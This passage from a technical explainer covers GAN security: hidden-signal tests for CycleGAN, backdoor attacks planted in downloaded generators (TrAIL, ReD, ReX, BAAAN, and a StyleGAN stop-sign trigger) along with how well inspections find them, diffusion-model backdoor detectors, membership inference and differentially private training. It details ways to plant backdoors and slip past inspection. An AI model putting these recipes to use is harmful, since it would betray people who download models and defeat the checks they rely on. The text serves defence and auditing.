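2. Add random noise of 1, 3 and 10 brightness levels to the maps, reconstruct the photos again, and measure the average change per pixel.
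3. Repeat the second step with a control, a map-to-photo generator trained only on real maps and without a cycle loss. It has never received a hidden signal, so its results show how much damage to expect from the visible content alone.

If $G$ relies only on visible content, the damage should grow roughly in proportion to the noise. With a hidden signal, it shoots up and then levels off, because there is soon nothing left to destroy. The results might look like these made-up figures, in brightness levels:

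| Noise added to the map | Change in the control's output | Change with a hidden signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 |

Running real maps through $G$ itself would take less compute than training a control, but it would be less reliable. Chu and colleagues' attack worked on almost any map, so $G$ may be overly sensitive to noise even when the map contains no hidden signal.

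A system trained with noise can pass this test and still hide information, because its signal may have become strong enough to survive the noise. The developer should also try a disturbance that wasn't part of training, such as JPEG compression or rounding pixels to legitimate map colours. Another test is to paint a few dots on a roof in the photo. If the map looks the same but the dots reappear in the reconstruction, the map contains a hidden signal, even if the system passed the noise test.

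To measure the security risk, the developer has to run Chu and colleagues' attack on the finished $G$, including any filter the real system uses, and record how large a change to the map the attack needs. If that change is still invisible, the defence hasn't solved the problem. The developer can then attach a digital signature to each map, so that $G$ only accepts maps that nobody has altered since $F$ made them. A signature doesn't stop anyone from reading the hidden signal, so the developer should also round maps meant for publication to their legitimate colours first.

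## Inspecting a generator trained by someone else

Many developers don't train their own generators. StyleGAN, a GAN that makes realistic faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, takes more than 41 days to train on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Developers without that kind of hardware can download a trained generator from a public collection. They usually don't receive the training data or the discriminator, and the supplier controls every parameter. A malicious supplier can therefore plant a backdoor more directly than an attacker who can only poison the data or take part in federated training.

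### What the attacker wants

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2022), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied how a supplier could do this and how a buyer might notice. A clean generator $G$ usually receives latent vectors of 100 or more random numbers from a normal distribution. The attacker supplies an altered generator $G^*$, which should output the attacker's target picture when it receives the trigger, a latent vector the attacker has chosen. For all ordinary latent vectors, $G^*$ should behave like a clean generator.

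The target output could be an offensive picture in a generator of children's cartoons, or real personal data in a generator that a company uses to anonymize records. Some buyers train other models on generated pictures, and *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) reports that a malicious GAN can pass a backdoor to a classifier this way without changing any labels.

The generator produces the target picture only if someone gives it the trigger. An insider could do this, and so could a customer of a service that accepts latent vectors. Rawat and colleagues argue that the backdoor can do harm even if nobody uses it. A compliance officer who learned of it would probably shut the generator down and order a check of everything trained on its output.

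The attacker combines the two aims in one loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) = L_{\text{stealth}}(\theta^*) + \lambda \, \| G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}; \theta^*) - x_{\text{target}} \|_2^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the parameters of $G^*$, $z_{\text{trigger}}$ is the trigger, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the target picture. The first term grows when the generator's ordinary output starts to look wrong. The second is the squared difference between the target and the generator's output for the trigger. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and any value between 1 and 100 gave a working backdoor in the researchers' tests.

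### Ways to plant the backdoor

The crudest method needs no training with this loss. The attacker adds a branch to the generator's code that outputs the target if the latent vector is the trigger and otherwise runs the clean generator. This achieves both aims perfectly. A buyer who looks at the structure will see the branch, but one who can only send latent vectors and look at pictures has practically no chance of finding it.

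According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any class of model, and no efficient test can find it through queries alone. A buyer who wants to inspect a generator therefore needs its weights.

Rawat and colleagues propose three less obvious attacks, which differ in the stealth term and in what the attacker needs:

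1. **TrAIL** (training with adversarial loss) trains a generator from scratch. The stealth term is the ordinary generator loss, so a discriminator still does most of the teaching. The attacker needs the training data, the training procedure and enough computing power for a full run.
2. **ReD** (retraining with distillation) starts from a copy of a finished clean generator. The stealth term is the average of $\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|_2^2$ over ordinary latent vectors, so the copy learns to imitate the original everywhere except at the trigger. The attacker needs neither the data nor a discriminator.
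3. **ReX** (retraining with expansion) also starts from a finished generator, but leaves its weights alone. The attacker adds new neurons to several consecutive layers and trains only those.

In the middle layers of a ReX generator, the new neurons and the original ones don't exchange any signals. The weight matrix of such a layer looks like this, with the original weights $W$ and the new weights $W^*$:

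$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

The last expanded layer combines the two streams. The new neurons have to contribute almost nothing for ordinary latent vectors, but they have to turn the normal picture into the target when the input is the trigger.

An earlier attack keeps the contest between networks and adds a player. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) trained one generator against two discriminators. The first compares the generator's ordinary output with the real training data, and the second compares its output on triggered latent vectors with real examples of the target. The generator tries to increase

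$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{\text{bd}}(G(z_{\text{bd}}))]$$

where $D_{\text{bd}}$ is the second discriminator and $z_{\text{bd}}$ is a latent vector with the trigger. The trigger is a value of −100 in the last position. All the other numbers stay random, so the attacker gets a new target picture each time.

Salem and colleagues chose part of the normal data as the backdoor's target, such as the digits 0 to 4 or women's faces. In ordinary use, their generators' FID scores were 0.8% worse than a clean generator's on handwritten digits and slightly better on two other datasets. A buyer couldn't recognize such a backdoor from any single picture, because each one is normal and only the proportions are wrong.

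BAAAN and TrAIL both require full control of the training run. BAAAN works only on GANs, while TrAIL also works on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are generators trained without a discriminator. ReD and ReX can also hide a whole second generator. In one test, a digit generator produced images of clothing whenever the first 50 numbers of its latent vector were 0.

### How well the attacks work

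Rawat and colleagues ran all four attacks on small GANs for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The target was a cartoon of a devil's face. They repeated each attack with five different triggers, each an ordinary random latent vector of 100 numbers. The target error in the table is the squared difference from the devil's face, summed over all pixels. For comparison, among a million pictures from the clean digit generator, the closest to the devil's face had an error of 1,820.

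| Generator | Target error, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Target error, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 7.68 | – | 51.43 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1.023 | 54.31 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | 2.261 | 53.56 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.003 | 51.52 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.003 | 51.63 |

All four generators produced a nearly perfect devil's face. ReD and ReX had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary pictures, and on MNIST their FID scores were slightly better than the clean generator's. BAAAN reduced quality the most, though its FID on CIFAR-10 rose by less than 6%.

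The attacker doesn't have to use a random trigger. ReD and ReX worked about as well when every number in the trigger was 0 or every number was 100. TrAIL did worse with an all-zero trigger, which raised its FID on MNIST to 278.

They then used ReX on the full-sized StyleGAN, with a stop sign as the target. StyleGAN first turns the 512 numbers of the latent vector into 512 new ones. It then sends 18 identical copies of these to different parts of the network that draws the face. If the 18 copies are allowed to differ, the same network can draw things that look nothing like a face. The attack uses this:

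1. Search for 18 vectors that make the drawing network produce a stop sign.
2. Replace the copying step with a trainable layer that has 512 inputs and 18 × 512 outputs.
3. Train this layer to output the stop-sign vectors for the trigger and the usual identical copies for everything else.

The attack took less than a day on one GPU. The new layer has 4.7 million parameters, which makes StyleGAN about 18% larger. Across 10,000 ordinary faces, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. The stop sign had some visible flaws, but it was easy to recognize.

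### Checking the structure and weights

The easiest inspection is to look at the file without running it. A buyer can expose the if-then branch at once by checking for parallel paths through the network, large blocks of zeros in the weights, unusually large bias values, odd operations that block gradients, and more parameters than similar generators have.

It also exposes ReX on the small GANs. The researchers doubled the size of every internal layer, so about half the entries in a middle layer's weight matrix are zeros. An attacker could reorder the neurons to break up the blocks of zeros, but the zeros would still be there.

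On StyleGAN, ReX changes only one layer, and the weights in that layer look normal. Rawat and colleagues consider the 18% increase in parameters substantial but not enough to raise immediate alarm. A buyer who knows StyleGAN's published design could still notice the attack, because the original copying step has no parameters and the altered one has 4.7 million. That comparison isn't possible for a custom generator without a published design. TrAIL and ReD can use a standard architecture, so inspecting the structure would not reveal them.

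The buyer can also run the generator and look for signs of an attack. Neurons that stay inactive for all ordinary latent vectors may be there to respond to the trigger. Output that changes a lot after tiny changes to the weights or the latent vector is another possible sign. The researchers recommend these checks but don't report how often those checks catch each attack.

### Generating a million pictures

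The next inspection is to generate a great many pictures and look for odd ones. A buyer with some of the training data can pick out the pictures that are least like it. Without any of that data, a buyer can group the generated pictures by similarity and look at those furthest from the centre of any group.

Random sampling can, in principle, find a backdoor whose trigger is a possible random draw. The usual neural networks are continuous, so a small enough change in the latent vector causes only a small change in the picture. The generator therefore can't jump from a normal digit to the devil's face. Suppose the target differs from every normal picture by at least $\epsilon$, and moving the latent vector by one unit changes the picture by at most $L$. Every latent vector within $\epsilon / L$ of the trigger then produces an abnormal picture. This region has some volume, so a random latent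 vector has a nonzero chance of landing in it.

The chance can be absurdly small, though. Rawat and colleagues give an example in which the trigger consists entirely of positive numbers, and training went so badly for the attacker that *every* latent vector with only positive numbers gives a bad picture. Each number is positive half the time. With 128 numbers, the bad region fills a share of

$$2^{-128} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-39}$$

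of the latent space. For such a small share, the chance of at least one bad picture in a million is almost exactly a million times as large, or about $3 \times 10^{-33}$. To have an even chance of seeing one, the buyer would need around $2 \times 10^{38}$ pictures. At a million pictures a second, that would take more than $10^{24}$ years.

(A million normal pictures do rule something out. If the buyer would recognize a bad picture, they can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about three in a million. That is useful against a generator that misbehaves now and then by accident.)

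A real attacker also makes the bad region much smaller than in this example. The altered digit generator and StyleGAN both switched abruptly from normal pictures to the target near the trigger, as the attacker wants.

### Searching for the trigger

The buyer can search for a suspected target instead of sampling at random. The search starts from a random latent vector and uses the gradient to adjust it, reducing the distance between the generated picture and the target. Rawat and colleagues ran this search from five starting points for each generator. The table gives the smallest squared difference from the devil's face that each method found.

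| Generator | Million samples, MNIST | Search, MNIST | Million samples, CIFAR-10 | Search, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 816 | 1,078 | 363 |

The search recovered the devil's face from the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD generators, even though none of the million samples resembled it. On ReX, it did no better than on a clean generator.

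The researchers suspect that the gradients vanish. In a ReX generator, the original neurons produce the normal image, and the added ones do almost nothing until the latent vector is very close to the trigger. Further away, a small step hardly changes what the added neurons contribute, so the gradient is little help in finding the trigger. Searching for a latent vector that makes the added neurons as active as possible worked better, but the buyer has to know which neurons those are. The blocks of zeros in the weights could identify them, at least in the small GANs. On a small VAE, the plain search did find the ReX backdoor, perhaps because a network with fewer parameters has smoother gradients.

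The search is less practical than these results suggest, because the researchers already knew the target. A buyer would have to guess the target, or search for latent vectors whose pictures are as far as possible from normal ones. If the target were like BAAAN's original one, where every picture is normal, the buyer would have nothing to search for.

The next table summarizes their findings. "With expertise" means that the inspection needs considerable skill or information about the attack.

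| Attack | What the attacker needs | Structure and weights | Million samples | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then branch | Finished generator | Yes | No | No |
| Target pictures added to the training data | Training data and procedure | No | Yes | Yes |
| BAAAN | Training data and procedure | No | No | With expertise |
| TrAIL | Training data and procedure | No | No | With expertise |
| ReD | Finished generator | No | No | With expertise |
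| ReX | Finished generator | With expertise | No | No |

Adding target pictures to the training data is easy to detect. The generator drew the target well only when those pictures made up at least 10% of the data, and at that level it also drew the target in ordinary use. The buyer shouldn't rely on the search to detect the StyleGAN attack. The researchers suggest it as the only remaining option, but ReX defeated the same search on the smaller GANs.

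### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can try to clean a generator by pruning it, without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary latent vectors through each of the four altered digit generators and switched off the least active outputs of the first layer, on the theory that the backdoor uses parts of the network that are otherwise idle. Switching off half of the outputs had little effect on ordinary digits. The backdoor survived almost unchanged in the BAAAN generator, but the trigger no longer produced the devil's face in the TrAIL, ReD and ReX generators. In the ReX generator, it produced a normal digit.

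Distillation worked on all four. The buyer trains a new generator of the same size to imitate the suspect one on ordinary latent vectors. The new generator is never trained on the trigger, so it doesn't learn the response. The target errors afterwards ranged from 980 for TrAIL to 2,314 for ReX. Distillation takes much more computation than pruning, and a buyer with the hardware for it may not have needed to download a generator. It also changed ordinary pictures far more than ReD or ReX had. The researchers call it a moderate success and say it may be impractical for a generator as large as StyleGAN.

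A cheaper idea is to keep training the downloaded generator on normal behaviour and hope that it forgets the trigger. *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The paper observes that published backdoor attacks on GANs and on diffusion models all use a loss of the same form,

$$L = L_o + \lambda L_b$$

where $L_o$ is the model's normal loss and $L_b$ measures how far the triggered output is from the target. It proposes this as a general recipe for both kinds of model, although the experiments it reports are on three types of GAN. One makes pictures from random numbers, one (SRGAN) sharpens small pictures, and the third is CycleGAN. The backdoors left picture quality roughly unchanged and made training 1.14 to 1.2 times as long for the last two.

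The researchers then continued training with $L_o$ alone. Picture quality fell slightly, but the triggers still produced clearly recognizable target pictures. The trigger probably almost never appears in the new training, as with the backdoored game agents that researchers retrained on clean games. Distillation has an advantage because the new generator starts without the backdoor.

### Keeping the trigger out

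A buyer who can't be sure that a generator is clean can still control its inputs. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An attacker who knows the seed can work out, say, the 50th latent vector the buyer will use and make it the trigger. Rawat and colleagues point out that the attacker could supply sample code with the seed already set. Few people would find that suspicious, because the official StyleGAN code does it too.

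The buyer should therefore choose seeds that nobody else can predict, and not accept latent vectors from users. The buyer should also be suspicious of a supplier who asks for an unusual distribution of latent vectors, since gaps in the distribution can hide the region around the trigger.

A service that has to accept latent vectors can at least check each vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the length is nearly always between 7 and 13. This check would reject BAAAN's trigger, which contains a −100, as well as the all-zero and all-100 triggers. It wouldn't stop a trigger drawn from the same normal distribution, like those in the main experiments.

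If the buyer uses unpredictable seeds and accepts no outside latent vectors, a trigger of this kind will almost certainly never come up. The main remaining risk is damage to the buyer's reputation if someone else finds the backdoor. But these precautions don't protect a generator that takes pictures as input. In the 2025 attacks on SRGAN and CycleGAN, the trigger was a noise pattern in the input picture, and any user who can upload a picture can include it.

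### Newer detectors for diffusion models

No newer detector made for GANs seems to have replaced the 2022 advice. Recent work has focused on diffusion models, which a buyer is now more likely to download. In the best-known attacks, the trigger is a pattern, such as a white square, added to the noise the model starts from.

Most model-level detectors first try to reconstruct the trigger, a step called trigger inversion. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes an early detector, Elijah, which estimates a pattern that shifts the denoising process as a trigger would, then checks whether different starting noise with this pattern leads to the same picture. If so, Elijah retrains the model to suppress the pattern's effect. Unlike ordinary further training, this retraining includes an approximation of the trigger. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also looks for a pattern that makes the output less varied.

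Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, improved on this with a detector called PureDiffusion. Elijah uses only the first denoising step, but a backdoored model removes a little of the trigger at every step. PureDiffusion looks for a pattern that explains these shifts across many steps, then refines it so that different starting noise leads to similar changes. It then applies two tests:

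1. It generates a set of pictures with the reconstructed trigger and another set without it. If the pictures without the trigger differ from each other at least five times as much as those with it, the model is suspect.
2. It compares the reconstructed trigger with ordinary noise. On a clean model, the reconstruction ends up close to zero, so a strong pattern is suspicious.

Either result is enough to flag the model, and each test covers a weakness of the other. When an attacker plants several target pictures, the output stays varied, and the first test alone classified only 66% of models correctly. When the trigger looks like noise, the second test alone classified 47% correctly. Using both tests raised accuracy to about 98% in both cases.

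Truong and Le tested 200 backdoored and 100 clean models trained on small images. The table shows the share of models each detector classified correctly, for three attacks. The easy triggers are the ones that came with the attacks, such as a white box, and the hard ones are more complicated, such as a large stop sign.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Easy | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
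| | Hard | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | Easy | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| | Hard | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Easy | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| | Hard | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

Calling every model backdoored would have scored 66.7%, and Elijah did worse than that on the hard triggers. TERD, another detector based on trigger inversion, did well until the triggers changed. PureDiffusion scored 82.7%, which means it still missed about a quarter of the backdoored models in that group. The researchers also chose the hard triggers themselves, and an attacker who knows how PureDiffusion works might find harder ones. This has already happened to Elijah and TERD, which both failed to catch the faint, unstructured triggers in *UIBDiffusion* (2024).

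PureDiffusion can't be run on a GAN as is, because a GAN generates an image in one pass and has no denoising steps to examine. The first test might work on triggers like BAAAN's, which fix part of the latent vector and leave the rest random. A buyer could search for values of a few numbers in the vector that make the output much less varied, but this would need testing.

Text-to-image models have a further weakness, since the trigger can be a word in the prompt. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attacks on diffusion models. The fastest, EvilEdit, needed 17 seconds and no training data to make a model draw a cat when a prompt containing the trigger asked for a dog. Its success rate was 61% when GPT-4o judged the pictures and 37% when an image classifier did. One known warning sign is that the model's attention maps, which link each word to parts of the picture, become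 nearly identical for all the words. *BackdoorDM* found this sign in an attack that always draws the same picture, but not in EvilEdit.

Several newer detectors check each prompt instead of the whole model. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) measures how much the model's noise estimate changes from one step to the next and compares this with the change for clean prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trains a detector on normal denoising, then swaps words in a suspicious prompt to find the trigger. *BlackMirror* (2026), which doesn't need the weights, looks for content in the picture that isn't in the prompt, varies the prompt, and raises an alarm if that content keeps appearing.

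*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) points out that such filters suit buyers who lack the resources to retrain or prune a large model. They can stop an attacker from using a backdoor, but a buyer can't use them to check beforehand that the model is clean.

### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

For some networks, even full access to the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The inputs must also be whole numbers, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated, and keeps a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input leaves the output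 almost unchanged. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, nobody can reliably tell such a network from an honestly generated one, even with unlimited computing power. Earlier proofs of this kind covered much simpler networks, and according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), they don't apply to ordinary pre-trained models.

The new proof doesn't cover GAN generators either. A generator usually expands a short latent vector into a large picture, and an attacker wants it to produce a particular output, not to find two inputs that produce the same output. Still, nobody has shown that a generator's weights must reveal a backdoor, and passing every inspection doesn't prove that a generator has none.

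The buyer's choice of supplier matters as much as the inspections. If the original maker publishes a checksum (a short code computed from the file), the buyer can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical to the original. Comparing checksums would expose the stop-sign attack on StyleGAN in seconds, without a search for the trigger, but it wouldn't help if the original maker had planted the backdoor.

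## Limiting what a GAN reveals about its training data

Developers who release a GAN have to consider what it reveals about the people in its training data. If a hospital trains a generator on scans of patients with a certain cancer, anyone who can show that a particular scan was in the training set learns that patient's diagnosis. Determining whether a record was in the training set is called membership inference, and GANs are especially vulnerable to it because their two networks are trained against each other.

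### Why the discriminator recognizes training records

Each round of training raises the discriminator's scores for the training records, but the discriminator never trains on real records outside that set. After many passes through the same data, it can therefore score the training records higher than other real records that look just as genuine.

Under the 2014 formula for the best discriminator, scores settle at ½ only if the discriminator trains on the whole distribution of real pictures. In practice it trains on a limited set, say 1,000 pictures, and the generator has almost no chance of producing an exact copy of any of them. A discriminator with unlimited capacity would therefore do best by scoring those 1,000 pictures 1 and everything else 0, which would make it a perfect test of whether a picture was in the training data. Real discriminators don't reach this extreme, but overfitting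 moves them toward it.

### The first attacks

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that needs no training. The attacker scores a set of candidate records with the discriminator and guesses that the $n$ highest-scoring records were in the training set, where $n$ is the size of that set.

An attacker who has access only to a GAN's generated samples can train a second GAN on those samples and use its discriminator to rank candidate records by how likely they are to be in the original training data. This works if the original generator's output is closer to its training records than to other real records.

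The table shows the share of the attacker's picks that were in the training set. For the fourth column, the attacker already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members.

| Dataset | Guessing | Samples alone | Samples and partial knowledge | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (faces) | 10% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 58% | 100% |
| Retina images | 20% | 22% | 81% | 95% |

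The retina figures may overstate the leak. The training set consisted of the eyes with more advanced disease, so an attack could do well just by telling sick eyes from healthier ones. The results also depended on the type of GAN. On CIFAR-10, an attack using the discriminator of a model called BEGAN scored only 19%.

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compares attackers with different levels of access. Its attack finds the generated picture closest to a candidate picture, and a small distance suggests that the candidate was in the training data. An attacker who can choose the latent vectors, or who has the generator's parameters, can search for a close match instead of relying on random samples.

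Some pictures are easy for any generator to imitate, so Chen and colleagues subtract the distance that a reference generator, trained on other data, achieves for the same picture:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, R(x \mid G_v)) - L(x, R(x \mid G_r))$$

Here $G_v$ is the victim, $G_r$ is the reference generator, $R$ is the closest match found, and $L$ is the distance. The attack's AUC is the probability that a random member of the training set looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5. For a GAN trained on 20,000 celebrity faces, the AUC was 0.54 when the attacker had only samples, 0.58 with control of the latent vectors, and 0.68 with the generator's parameters. Hayes and colleagues' attack, which used the discriminator, reached 0.91.

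The next table gives the AUC for a GAN trained on intensive-care records.

| Training records | Samples alone | Generator's parameters | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

More training data made one GAN's samples and generator much safer, but did little to protect its discriminator. A second GAN's discriminator was better protected, with an attack AUC of only 0.73 at 8,192 training records.

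### Counting the people an attack can identify

These GANs and the researchers' method of scoring the attacks are now mostly of historical interest. An average such as the AUC can be close to 0.5 even when an attack identifies a few people with near certainty. Auditors now prefer the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags).

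Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 were in the training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 100 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members. About 53% of the flagged candidates are members, compared with 10% of candidates picked at random. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the attack would flag only 9 non-members, and about 92% of the flagged candidates would be members.

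By contrast, an attack with a 60% true-positive rate and a 50% false-positive rate flags 600 members but also 4,500 non-members, so only 12% of the records it flags are members. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), such an attacker can't reliably attribute a leak to any specific record.

### Recent audits

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-MIA*, audited nine generators on 48 tabular datasets. They assumed that the attacker has the synthetic dataset and perhaps a reference set of similar real records, but not the model. For each synthetic dataset, they ran many attacks and reported the best result. The table shows the averages for five of the generators.

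| Generator | Type | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| AdsGAN | GAN | 0.546 | 4.1% |
| PATE-GAN | GAN with differential privacy | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion model | 0.569 | 5.8% |
| RealTabFormer | Transformer | 0.594 | 7.2% |

Random guessing would give 1% in the last column. With CTGAN's 3.9%, the attacker in the example above would flag 39 members and 90 non-members, so about 30% of the flagged records would be members. The GANs leaked less than the newer models, which also made better synthetic data. Models trained on smaller datasets tended to leak more.

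Part of the measured leak may come from choosing the best attack after seeing the results. For a dataset of 500 records, Ward and colleagues' split leaves only 50 non-members to test on. An attack that scores records at random would flag about 2% of the members before its first false positive, and the best of a dozen independent random attacks would flag about 6%. With 1,000 non-members, the effect is negligible. An auditor with little data should therefore choose the attack using one set of records and measure its success on another.

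One of the strongest attacks in the audit was Gen-LRA, which Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe in detail. The attacker estimates a probability distribution from the reference set $R$, then again with the candidate $x$ added, and compares how well the two explain the synthetic data $S$:

$$I(x) = \log \hat{p}(S \mid R \cup \{x\}) - \log \hat{p}(S \mid R)$$

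A large increase suggests that $x$ was in the training set. In practice, the attack uses only the ten or so synthetic records nearest to $x$, because the rest add noise. It works best when a generator makes several loose variations on a training record instead of one near-copy.

Two audits of synthetic medical records found no leak. In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, an attack on CTGAN and a variational autoencoder identified 4.6–5.2% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* also reports attack AUCs near 0.5 for two GANs. But one failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the most effective attack varies between datasets. Even Gen-LRA was the best attack on only about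 a quarter of the tables in *Synth-MIA*, so an audit should include several attacks.

Developers often check whether synthetic records are closer to the training data than to other real records, without running any attacks. Ward and colleagues found that this measure was only weakly correlated with attack success (r = 0.225). Even a striking match between a synthetic record and a training record can be a coincidence. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) estimates how often this happens by counting rare details that appear in both the synthetic data and real records held out from training.

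### Deciding what to release

The easiest protection is to withhold the discriminator. Users don't need it to generate samples, and most developers discard it after training, though some publish the whole model so that others can continue training it. Old checkpoints and backups also need protection, because Hayes and colleagues' attack works just as well with a stolen discriminator as with a published one.

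The results for celebrity faces suggest that releasing samples instead of the generator reduces the risk further. Ward, Wang and Cheng also recommend keeping the model's design secret, since some attacks involve training copies of the model. I'd treat secrecy as an extra precaution, because Gen-LRA works without knowledge of the design.

Reducing overfitting also helps, and the best way to do it is to get more training data, if the developer can. Hayes and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random connections during training. On the 500 most photographed people in LFW, dropout cut the attack's advantage over guessing from 52 to 23 percentage points, but training took longer. They also suggest running the discriminator attack during training and stopping when the samples look good but the attack still does badly.

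*privGAN* (2020) adds a second contest to GAN training. The developer splits the data into $N$ parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional discriminator is trained to identify which generator made a sample, and the generators are rewarded for making this hard. A generator that copied records from its own part would be easy to identify, so training favours features that all the parts share. A weight, $\lambda$, sets how much the second contest influences training.

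In the paper's tests, privGAN reduced membership inference and lost less quality than the differentially private GANs it was compared with. But it offers no formal privacy guarantee, and *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) considers it unsuitable for small training sets. This is a serious drawback because small sets leak the most, and splitting them leaves each generator-discriminator pair with even less data.

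### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A randomized training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the possible training results, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance, such as 0.00001, for exceeding that limit.

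To see what this means for an attacker, let $D$ contain the candidate's record and $D'$ be the same dataset without it. Let $S$ be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1% false positives, no attack can have more than about 2.7% true positives. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing at that false-positive rate. The guarantee also covers one record at a time. For someone with ten photographs in the data, the effective $\varepsilon$ is ten times as large. (It also doesn't cover what a whole class looks like, which is what a malicious participant in federated training can try to reconstruct.)

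In a GAN, only the discriminator needs noise. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, describe one update of the standard method, known as DPGAN:

1. Compute the discriminator's gradient separately for each record in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length, so that no record can have more influence than this.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and update the discriminator with the result.

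The generator then trains normally. It learns about the real data only through the discriminator, so the discriminator's privacy guarantee also covers the generator and all its samples. This follows from a property of differential privacy called post-processing, which means that nothing computed from a private result can weaken the guarantee without going back to the data. *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018) warns that adding noise to both networks makes the results much worse.

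A DPGAN's privacy guarantee also covers its discriminator, so the developer could release it. *A self-attention-based differentially private tabular GAN with high data utility* (2023) describes another private GAN, GS-WGAN, which trains the discriminator without noise and adds noise only to the gradients that the generator receives. This needs less noise, but the discriminator has to stay secret.

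Bie and colleagues measured the drop in quality at $\varepsilon = 9.32$. The last two columns show how well a classifier trained only on generated pictures did on real ones.

| Dataset | FID, no privacy | FID, private | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.4 | 12.8 | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.5 | 62.3 | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 30.0 | 170.8 | 92.0% | 82.4% |

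The privately trained GANs still produce useful digits, but their faces are much worse, even with a privacy budget that guarantees very little. Earlier private GANs did worse still, partly because noise weakens the discriminator, which then gives the generator poor feedback. Bie and colleagues restored the balance between the two by taking more discriminator steps per generator step. On MNIST, going from 1 to 50 lowered the FID from 205.3 to 18.5 and used no extra privacy budget, because the total number of discriminator steps stayed the same. They note that private diffusion models do even better, so a developer who needs this guarantee may prefer a diffusion model to a GAN.

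A little noise can weaken an attack even when the formal privacy guarantee is meaningless. Chen and colleagues added so little that $\varepsilon$ was over ten billion, yet the AUC of their attack using the generator's parameters fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Image quality hardly changed, but training took ten times as long.

### PATE-GAN and faulty implementations

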